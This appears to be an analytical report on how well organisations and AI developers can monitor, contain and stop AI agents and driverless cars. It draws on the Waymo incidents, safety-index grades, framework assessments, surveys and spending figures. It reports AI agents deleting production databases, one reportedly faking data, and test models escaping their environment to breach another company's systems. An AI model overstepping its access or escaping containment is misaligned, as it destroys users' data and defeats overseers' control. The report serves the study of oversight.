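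### When cars stop and wait for a person

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem in San Francisco, where its cars caused trouble by stopping as they were designed to.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer. This human checkpoint with a cautious default works well when one car on a quiet street needs confirmation, but during the power cut hundreds of cars reached dark lights on the same afternoon.

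Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began.

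Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the cars in the rest. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation backlog. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, so the system worked most of the time.

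Waymo's remote workers faced the same kind of backlog as the example company's 44 reviewers when all 1,000 agents raised flags at once. The hotline that emergency services used also backed up. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

To end the failure, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, because freezing every car in place would have left some in the middle of junctions. It then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

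Waymo's explanation of the backlog is unusually direct evidence that a safeguard had fallen behind. The company said it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The checks had worked during smaller power cuts, but that was evidently a poor guide to how they would cope with one affecting a third of the city. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

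Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the reviewers' workload but leaves more decisions to the cars, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although the company didn't say how many of those a person confirmed.

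In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that also set time limits. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The second requirement gives local officials a limited kill switch that clears an area instead of stopping the cars where they are.

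### Stopping quickly and restarting too soon

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 concern what happens after a stop. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator; *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the regulator's data; and two news reports, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

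| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events, Waymo cars drive past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
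| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 cars |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 18 November | Waymo has stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them |
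| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still unfinished |

The fleet-wide stop in May worked well. Seven cars made the same error on one day, and Waymo took the whole fleet's freeway driving out of ordinary service the next. But the repair failed. After Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, cars drove into another closure, and this time the regulator ordered the stop in California six days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles described the events as "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed.

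Another of Waymo's repairs may not have worked. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are looking into repeated cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Most happened after Waymo reported putting a software fix in place.

Waymo could copy a circuit breaker's half-open state by returning a few cars to freeways with construction zones and adding more only if those behave correctly. It is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and California wants proof that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. These steps rightly check whether the cause of the failures is gone, but failures this rare may not show up in a short trial.

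Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, and none of the events in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. The company also cites a record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. That record is a good reason not to take every Waymo off the road, but a weaker reason to keep the cars on freeways, because an average over all driving can hide one situation that the software repeatedly gets wrong. Restricting driving only in that situation seems about right, and it was far less disruptive than halting the whole service would have been.

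The pause had become a larger repair job by the end of November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The second recall addresses the cars' failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

### A limit that reached every car in a day

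Waymo's response to a flooded road in April 2026 shows a safeguard working, at least at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that on 20 April an unoccupied car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. That same day, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps. NHTSA later confirmed by letter that every affected car had received the interim update by the end of the day.

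Shared software can spread a restriction to every machine as quickly as it spreads a fault. Waymo changed the behaviour of its whole fleet after a single car's bad encounter, and it could reduce the risk without first fully understanding the flaw or finishing a permanent repair.

In May, Waymo cars still encountered floodwater during flash flooding in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Limits based on weather and maps probably help less when water rises faster than anyone can update them, so Waymo had to take the broader step of pausing its service there.

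### Why public cases are a poor guide to frequency

The two deleted databases became famous because their owners wrote about them on X. Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in the support forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after he asked it to analyse a connection error. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The thread has no replies. Abdelwahab writes that the agent now asks users to review every destructive operation, so either the deletion came before that safeguard or the customer approved it, perhaps without realising what it would do.

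Companies have good reasons to keep failures private. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report on the Kiro outage, and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Waymo told regulators at a hearing on 9 January that only a "small number" of stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles during the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo said the number of stoppages was confidential and released it three weeks later, but reserved the right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports secret.

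Successful containment is even less visible. If a gateway refuses an agent's request to delete a database, the agent tries something else and the company has no outage to explain. Suppose agents make 10,000 serious errors and safeguards contain 9,900 of them. If the public hears of half the 100 errors that escape but only one in 1,000 of the contained errors, it will hear of 50 failures and about ten successes. Safeguards would appear to fail 83% of the time when they actually fail 1% of the time.

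Contained failures occasionally become public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and reached the systems of another company, which detected and contained the intrusion, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026).

Even recorded cases may be wrong in important details. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry partly labelled as AI-generated, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Early reports of the PocketOS case likewise described months of lost data, which was what Crane believed when he wrote his post. Neither loss was permanent, but a count of permanent losses based on first reports would include both.

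Estimating how often systems fail requires knowing how often they work. This is easier to estimate for driverless cars than for coding agents. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business, so the seven cars that drove into closed lanes on 18 May were a tiny fraction of the total. But most of those zones may be on ordinary streets, and the failure rate on freeways could be much higher. For the two deleted databases, there is not even a rough count of how many others agents handled safely that month. Surveys can reach some companies whose failures never became public, but they depend on what respondents noticed and are willing to admit.

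The cases are better evidence of gaps in individual safeguards than of how common such failures are. Replit's agent could reach live data from a development environment, Railway's API had no undo, and Knight's risk monitor couldn't stop the firm's orders. A company can also compare its own arrangements for stopping a system with the delays in these cases. A team that needs 20 minutes to find the right person to halt its agents would have been far too slow to help PocketOS, and the same delay would have cost Knight a lot of money.

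Warnings that came before a failure should be interpreted more cautiously. Ninety-seven emails look damning after a $460 million loss, but a trading firm's software may send thousands of automated messages that don't matter, and many complaints on a support forum never lead to anything worse. People can tell which warnings mattered only in hindsight. Knight could have made the emails useful by preventing the router from starting after a failed installation, instead of relying on someone to notice them.

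The repairs also provide some evidence about investment. Replit started separating its databases over a weekend, and Railway closed the gap in its API within a week. Both companies could very likely have afforded these changes earlier, but probably nobody had made them a priority. That would be a failure to invest engineers' time, even if the cost was small. Waymo's freeway problem is different, since months of work and a software update did not prevent a repeat, and a bigger budget might not have either.

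## What published assessments and company surveys show

Public failures expose gaps at a handful of companies. Assessments and surveys cover many more, including companies that have had no public failures. Researchers and advocacy groups grade AI developers on the safeguards those developers describe, while vendors and trade bodies ask organisations that use agents what controls they have. Both methods depend mostly on what companies publish or say, because few outsiders can test a company's kill switch.

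### Grades for AI developers

In August 2026 Guidelight graded five AI companies from 0 to 5 on six practices, several of which match the safeguards in the database example. Logging and outside review each averaged 1.8. Gated actions, which a system can't take without clearance, averaged 1.6, as did circuit breakers. Containment plans averaged 1.2.

All of these averages are in the bottom half of the scale, but their order means little. The gap between 1.8 and 1.2 is a total of three points across five companies, so a single company could close it by publishing a thorough containment plan. The averages also hide differences between companies. An average of 1.2 could mean that four companies scored 1 and the fifth scored 2, so nobody has a good plan. It could also mean that one company scored 5, another scored 1 and the other three scored 0, which would show that a good plan is feasible but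 most companies haven't made the effort.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and a much wider range of topics. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades and published the results in July:

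| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
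| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

Four of the eight companies with earlier grades were graded lower this time, and only Meta improved. The institute had added two indicators, one on military uses of AI and one on how companies respond to major safety incidents. A company could lose marks on either without changing its sandboxes or monitors, so the lower grades don't show that safeguards weakened.

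Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-. If all seven reviewers graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one area.

The overall grades are at best a rough guide to containment, because most of the 37 indicators measure other things, such as watermarking, user privacy or the treatment of whistleblowers. The most relevant indicator, on internal monitoring and control, is one of four that count towards the grade for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+. The other three cover a company's long-term strategy, its own safety research and its support for outside research. A company with excellent monitoring could still get a poor grade for existential safety if it had no strategy for much more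 powerful AI.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links a breach of a safety threshold to a decision about deployment. Knight Capital's risk monitor also lacked a link between a breach and a decision to act. The reviewers found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff start using it widely.

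### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. Of the four companies at the bottom of the institute's table, only xAI is on METR's list. Z.ai is not on the list either.

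*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessment, done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gives a written reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

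The scoring is easiest to understand from the "if-then" rule that a good framework should contain. A company chooses a measure of risk and a measure of how well its safeguards work, and sets a threshold for each. If the risk reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. A rule for the company with 1,000 agents might go like this:

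- **Risk:** agents can complete half of all eight-hour tasks unaided.
- **Required safeguard:** the monitor catches at least 95% of harmful commands planted by testers.
- **If the monitor falls short:** the company runs no agents on tasks that long.

An outsider could check whether the company had kept to this rule, but not whether it had kept a promise to apply "appropriate" monitoring when risks become "severe". Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such vague language. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development.

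The assessment also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company had a perfect audit policy and no monitoring policy, and another had the reverse, each might score 50%, but the ceiling would be 100%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
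| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. Immature science is hard to accept as an excuse for this large gap in governance, because other industries worked out how to run audits and appoint risk officers long ago. It is plausible, however, that nobody yet knows how to set thresholds well, since even a company that combined everyone's best work would score only 28% in that area.

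Most sandboxes, monitors and similar safeguards would fall under reducing risks, although the study uses "containment" more narrowly, for security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or copying itself out. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system were especially limited, because companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would apply.

The criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a framework is 18% as safe as it should be. Low scores may also be natural in such a young field, according to the study. The scores are a year old, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated frameworks since the previous index. The Future of Life Institute describes the current frameworks as fuller, though its panel still complained that they sometimes lacked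 numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. The panel graded frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's study, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement from a separate method would have been.

The frameworks also cover only catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so a company could get full marks without addressing the risk of an agent deleting 40,000 orders. They are therefore reasonable evidence of how developers prepare for the worst cases, but provide almost no information about protection from the ordinary accidents that have happened to customers.

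### Weakened pledges to pause

A pledge to pause is meant to be a company-wide fail-safe that stops the development or deployment of a model if it approaches an agreed level of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

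The companies argue that if the most careful developer stops alone, the others will carry on, and the most advanced models may end up with whoever cares least about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause under the right conditions.

But according to the institute, a pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Real companies would influence one another, which might raise or lower the odds, but a pause that needs every company's consent is much less likely than one that needs a single company's.

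Conditions that refer to competitors can also weaken safeguards gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a company's risk relative to what its competitors are already doing. If one company relaxes a safeguard slightly, a second can match it without adding much to the total risk, and the first can then cite the second's change to justify relaxing another safeguard, without any single step looking reckless. They also found that companies had revised commitments without publishing a list of changes or the reasons for them, which makes it hard to tell whether a revision was a sensible correction or weakened the commitment.

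The weakening of these pledges probably matters less for containment than the headlines suggest. A company that refuses to stop developing new models can still switch off a faulty agent. OpenAI also paused some of its training in July 2026, seven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so a company with a weakened pledge may still stop when it has a serious incident. Under the original pledges, companies would have stopped before an incident, and they have since weakened that commitment.

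### Plans for when prevention fails

Low marks for containment plans fit a broader criticism of developers' policies. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies concentrate on prevention, through capability tests, pre-release checks and usage limits, and neglect the ability to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes borrowing from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection, where organisations agree in advance on what they will do, share protocols and have a permanent forum for coordination.

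The database agent could run on one firm's model, in a second firm's data centre, and start deleting a third firm's records. Each firm may have a working kill switch, but if they haven't agreed who calls whom, how callers prove their identity and which firm acts first, the agent will keep deleting records while they work it out. A plan also needs more than a contact, as San Francisco's emergency staff found when Waymo's hotline kept them on hold.

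Assessments differ on where the weakness lies. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, Verma (2026) says that AI developers moved quickly to tighten containment after agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer, but argues that detection is now the problem because people can't contain what they can't see. The institute's reviewers had nearly the opposite worry about some developers' reliance on interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) and on reading a model's written reasoning, objecting that "detection is not prevention".

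Both complaints can be right, since stopping an agent takes both a warning and a working off switch. But if Verma is right about the pace of change, grades from August may already understate what the leading developers have done about containment. The monitoring grades may also be too high if the systems have become harder to monitor since then.

Outsiders know least about what developers do with models they haven't released. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning claim "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases. Both have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their claim goes further than any public document, and outsiders can't easily check it. If true, it would matter a great deal, because developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents and get the newest models first.

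Some evidence supports at least a weaker version of the claim. The panel recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks before wide internal use, which implies that the panel thought OpenAI had been doing so too late. Other companies have made progress on paper. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover internal use, and the panel credited Z.ai with some measures against internal threats. Yet only three of the 34 questions in the institute's survey of companies were about internal deployment, compared with 16 about whistleblowing, so even a company that answered every question would have revealed fairly little about it.

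### Whether low grades mean weak safeguards

All of these scorecards measure only what companies disclose about their safeguards. A company might have a good reason to keep a safeguard private, since publishing a monitor's rules in detail would help anyone trying to avoid them.

Rankings in the *AI Safety Index* may partly reflect which companies answered its survey. The five that answered took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Answering gave the reviewers more evidence to reward and was itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Another of the ten was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its policy views rather than its safeguards.

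SaferAI acknowledges that its study has the same limitation, since documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. Actual practice may be better or worse than the documents imply. The code freeze at Replit existed only in writing, and if Chan and Manning are right, practice inside some companies is also worse than their documents imply.

So a low grade doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. Three things survive the objection, though.

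Some safeguards depend on people outside the developer knowing about them. A supplier, customer or government that may need to ask a developer to halt something has to know whom to call and what that person can do. Poor disclosure therefore weakens these safeguards, as well as leaving a gap in the evidence.

Second, secrecy can explain missing technical details, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out governance details. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a company has an internal auditor, or which committee can stop a deployment. A company that wanted to protect its monitor's rules could let an outside reviewer inspect them in private and publish only the verdict. Guidelight's average of 1.8 for outside review suggests that developers do little of this, or at least disclose little of it.

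Third, the weakened pledges are visible in the documents themselves, which now promise less than they used to, whether or not a company would ever have kept its promise to pause.

The grades and the other evidence suggest that outsiders can't tell how well leading AI developers can stop their systems, and that most companies have given outsiders little reason for confidence. They don't show that these developers have no working means of stopping their systems, and OpenAI's shutdown in July is a direct counterexample to that claim.

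### What organisations that use agents report

Surveys get around the disclosure problem by asking people about their own organisations, usually without naming them. Three have produced widely quoted figures:

| Who ran the survey | Main business | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks | Sells software that controls access to sensitive data | 60% of 225 security leaders had no way to contain an agent rapidly |
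| Cloud Security Alliance | Trade body whose members include security vendors | 65% of 418 respondents reported an incident related to agents |
| Writer | Sells AI agents to businesses | 35% could not shut an agent down |

Kiteworks has an interest in the answer, since security leaders who worry about runaway agents are likely customers. The same is true of many Cloud Security Alliance members. Writer sells agents, so it has reason not to frighten people away from them, but it may want to suggest that other companies' agents are harder to control.

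A sponsor can influence a survey without anyone lying, by choosing the questions, the respondents and the result to put in the headline. The question "Can you contain an agent rapidly?" leaves each respondent to decide what counts as rapid. A security leader who has just read about PocketOS might think of nine seconds, while another might be satisfied with an hour.

The samples are large enough that chance is a smaller worry than who chose to answer. If both samples were random, the true figure would probably be between about 54% and 66% for the survey of 225 security leaders, and between about 60% and 70% for the one with 418 respondents. But if only 30% of organisations have had an incident, and people who have had one are four times as likely to complete a survey about agents, the survey would report 63%. That is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's figure and more than double the true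 rate. Nobody knows whether the real difference in willingness is close to fourfold, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias it causes.

Another problem with the incident figure is that organisations using many agents will nearly always have had an incident of some kind. If each agent has a 1% chance of causing one in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with ten agents has about a 10% chance of at least one, and an organisation with 100 agents has a 63% chance. A figure of 65% could therefore come from dangerous agents or from large numbers of fairly reliable ones. "Incident" can also mean a deleted database or an embarrassing email, so the figure is poor evidence of how much harm incidents do. It is still decent evidence that trouble with agents is common among the organisations that responded.

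The two figures on stopping agents are more relevant to containment. An organisation that can't shut an agent down at all can't contain it rapidly either, so the 35% would be part of the 60%. The remaining 25% could stop an agent, but only slowly. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is only one way to fit the figures together, though a natural one.

These surveys may also overstate companies' safeguards, because respondents report what they believe, and people often believe they have safeguards that they don't. Jer Crane of PocketOS, for example, would presumably have answered wrongly if a survey had asked what his own token could do. A company that last tested its kill switch two years ago will probably still report that it has one.

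If half of the 60% of security leaders who reported no rapid containment were exaggerating or had misunderstood the question, 30% of the sample would still lack it. Only a very large bias would bring the number down to a level that a company with 1,000 agents could ignore. But the surveys can't support a precise figure for the whole economy, and the Kiteworks results don't establish that 60% of all companies lack a kill switch.

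A better survey would ask for facts that respondents can look up, such as when they last stopped a working agent on purpose, how long it took, and whether the agent had any other credentials left. The answers would give a distribution of stopping delays, which current surveys don't, and an answer of "never" would also be informative. Ideally, an organisation with no product to sell would survey a random sample of companies and follow up with those that didn't reply.

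### What product documentation adds

As evidence, product documentation falls between a developer's promises and users' survey answers. The company selling the product writes it, but customers can check much of it by trying the product. A programmer can confirm in a few minutes that Codex asks before it leaves its sandbox, but customers can't test a safeguard inside OpenAI's own research organisation.

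The leading coding agents have documented safeguards, which counts against the claim that such mechanisms are missing. Their default settings matter more than the full list of options because many users never change them. For example, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed the usual safeguard for many users without asking them.

Many Claude Code users turn the defaults off, so documentation alone would give too favourable a picture of how people run the tool. Users also may not read the documentation, even if it is accurate.

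This helps explain why many customers report that they can't stop an agent even though developers offer real safeguards. A coding tool comes with a stop button for the person using it, but an organisation with agents from several suppliers, running under different employees' accounts, has to build its own way to find and stop them all. If it hasn't recorded which credentials each agent holds, pressing stop in every product may still leave some of the agents' access in place.

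### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

The scorecards and the surveys have different biases. Graders mark companies down for what they don't publish, while surveys attract people who are already worried and often come from firms that profit from that worry. Neither bias obviously explains the findings of the other source, so agreement between the two is some evidence that they are right.

The assessments and surveys agree most clearly that responses to AI failures are weak. The companies Guidelight scored averaged 1.2 out of 5 for containment plans, Mengesha finds that developers' policies neglect what happens after prevention fails, and Kiteworks and Writer both report large groups of users who can't stop an agent quickly or at all. The PocketOS and Waymo incidents also fit this pattern, since recovery was slow in the first and the stop was slow in the second.

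The agreement between these sources is weaker than it might look, because they cover different organisations. A developer's plan for a dangerous model could improve without any change in a retailer's ability to halt an invoice agent, and vice versa. The sources also don't show that response has been getting worse as the use of agents grows. Guidelight's grades and the three survey figures each cover only a single point in time. The *AI Safety Index* follows companies over time, but it covers so much besides containment that its falling grades can't settle the question.

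The best evidence of a change over time is therefore that the pledges to pause have weakened while the models have become more capable. The best evidence in the other direction is Verma's account of how developers tightened containment after the summer's incidents. Developers can apparently strengthen their safeguards quickly after something goes wrong, which makes it harder to argue that they couldn't have done so before.

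## What spending shows, and why safeguards might fall behind

Developers who could have strengthened their safeguards before something went wrong may have spent too little on them. This is hard to test because no large AI company reports its spending on containment separately. Companies publish detailed figures on what they spend to grow, but their spending on safeguards can only be estimated from proxies.

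### Spending on scale

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The year's total is nearly three times that of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

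The ratio of safety spending to this $720 billion total would mean very little, because it would be tiny even for a very careful developer. One reason is that capital spending buys assets that last for years, while a safety team's salaries pay for one year of work. Google gives its servers a useful life of six years, so $600 billion of servers would cost about $100 billion a year. The chips also serve many customers besides the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

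Growth rates would make a fairer comparison. If spending on scale has nearly tripled in two years, spending on safeguards must have nearly tripled too to keep pace, but no company has published figures that show whether it has.

### Spending on safeguards

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks its use of compute, the processing power its chips supply. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI itself used about 12%.

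The 6% covers a single week and all safety work, some of which has little to do with stopping agents. It also leaves out the compute that serves customers, where monitors for customers' agents may run. Compute is a poor measure of safeguards that mainly need engineers, such as scoped credentials, but outsiders can check it. Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research and plans to let independent evaluators verify its figures.

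OpenAI has published the clearest cost figure for a single containment measure. After the July breach, it began monitoring its riskiest work with a new system that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. The system would add 2% to the company's total compute bill if it covered a tenth of its compute, and 10% if it covered half. Either amount would be a serious investment in monitoring.

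In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

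Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have shrunk relative to the company's total compute, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. To keep up with scaling, a pledge would have to be a share of current compute.

Staff numbers are only a rough guide to how much work goes into containment. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Many of them don't work on containment, and the count probably leaves out security engineers who build sandboxes at cloud companies. Research grants are an even weaker guide, because companies pay for most containment out of their engineering budgets. OpenAI's best-known grant programme, announced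 in December 2023, offered $10 million for research on the safety of superhuman systems.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a robust fall in safety's share of Anthropic's published research. It suggests that the teams building products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more, which would lower that share without any cut in safety research. A company can also improve its monitors for a year without publishing anything about them.

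For companies that use agents, the figure usually cited comes from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots. Its February 2026 survey of 300 leaders at large organisations found that their organisations spend about 6% of their security budgets on AI-agent risk, which matches Anthropic's 6% only by coincidence. Agent risk includes attacks by other people's agents, so the share spent on containing a company's own agents must be smaller. A tenth of the organisations don't track agent risk separately, so some of their spending on it may be recorded under other headings. An earlier survey for Arkose Labs found that companies spent a third of their cybersecurity budgets on AI, but that included AI tools for defence.

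In the 2026 survey, 97% of the leaders expected a material security or fraud incident involving agents within a year. Anhaia (2026), in *97% Expect a Major AI Agent Incident This Year*, a blog post for programmers, argues that this is inconsistent with 6% of the budget. The two could be consistent, because a company that is almost certain of a $50,000 incident would be foolish to spend $1 million preventing it. The survey did not cover how much the incidents would cost or how much the spending would prevent.

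Better data is feasible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and disclose the totals by type, with monitoring as a separate type. They think robust audits could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has slowed its research. But if the 6% means percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

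The spending data therefore can't show whether safeguards lag behind scaling. But there are four reasons to expect that they might, and each leads to predictions that can be tested against other evidence.

### Prevention earns little credit

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why companies neglect improvements they know would be worthwhile. Over a decade, they did more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to cars. They focused on maintenance, training and better production methods, but safeguards for agents are similar because they also take time now and bring benefits later, if at all.

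In their model, a team's output is the hours it works multiplied by its capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability grows slowly when people invest time in it and wears away when they don't. Suppose the engineers who run the company's 1,000 agents fall behind their target for automating new tasks. The feedback works like this:

1. Managers see the gap between output and target, and put pressure on the team.
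2. The engineers work longer hours, which closes some of the gap at once.
3. Better tools and methods would close it for good, but they take months to develop and may not work.
4. When the engineers have no more hours to give, they take time from upkeep. They skip a test of the kill switch and put off narrowing the agents' credentials. Output rises again, because old safeguards don't stop working the day people stop maintaining them.
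5. Capability slowly wears away. Agents fail more often, and the engineers spend their days cleaning up.
6. The gap reopens, wider than before. Managers add more pressure, which leaves even less time for upkeep.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can also run the other way, when better methods free up time that the team puts into further improvements. They found this was the exception, partly because managers tended to respond to early gains by raising targets or cutting staff. A company using AI agents could face the same choice between putting the time they save into safeguards and using it to launch more agents.

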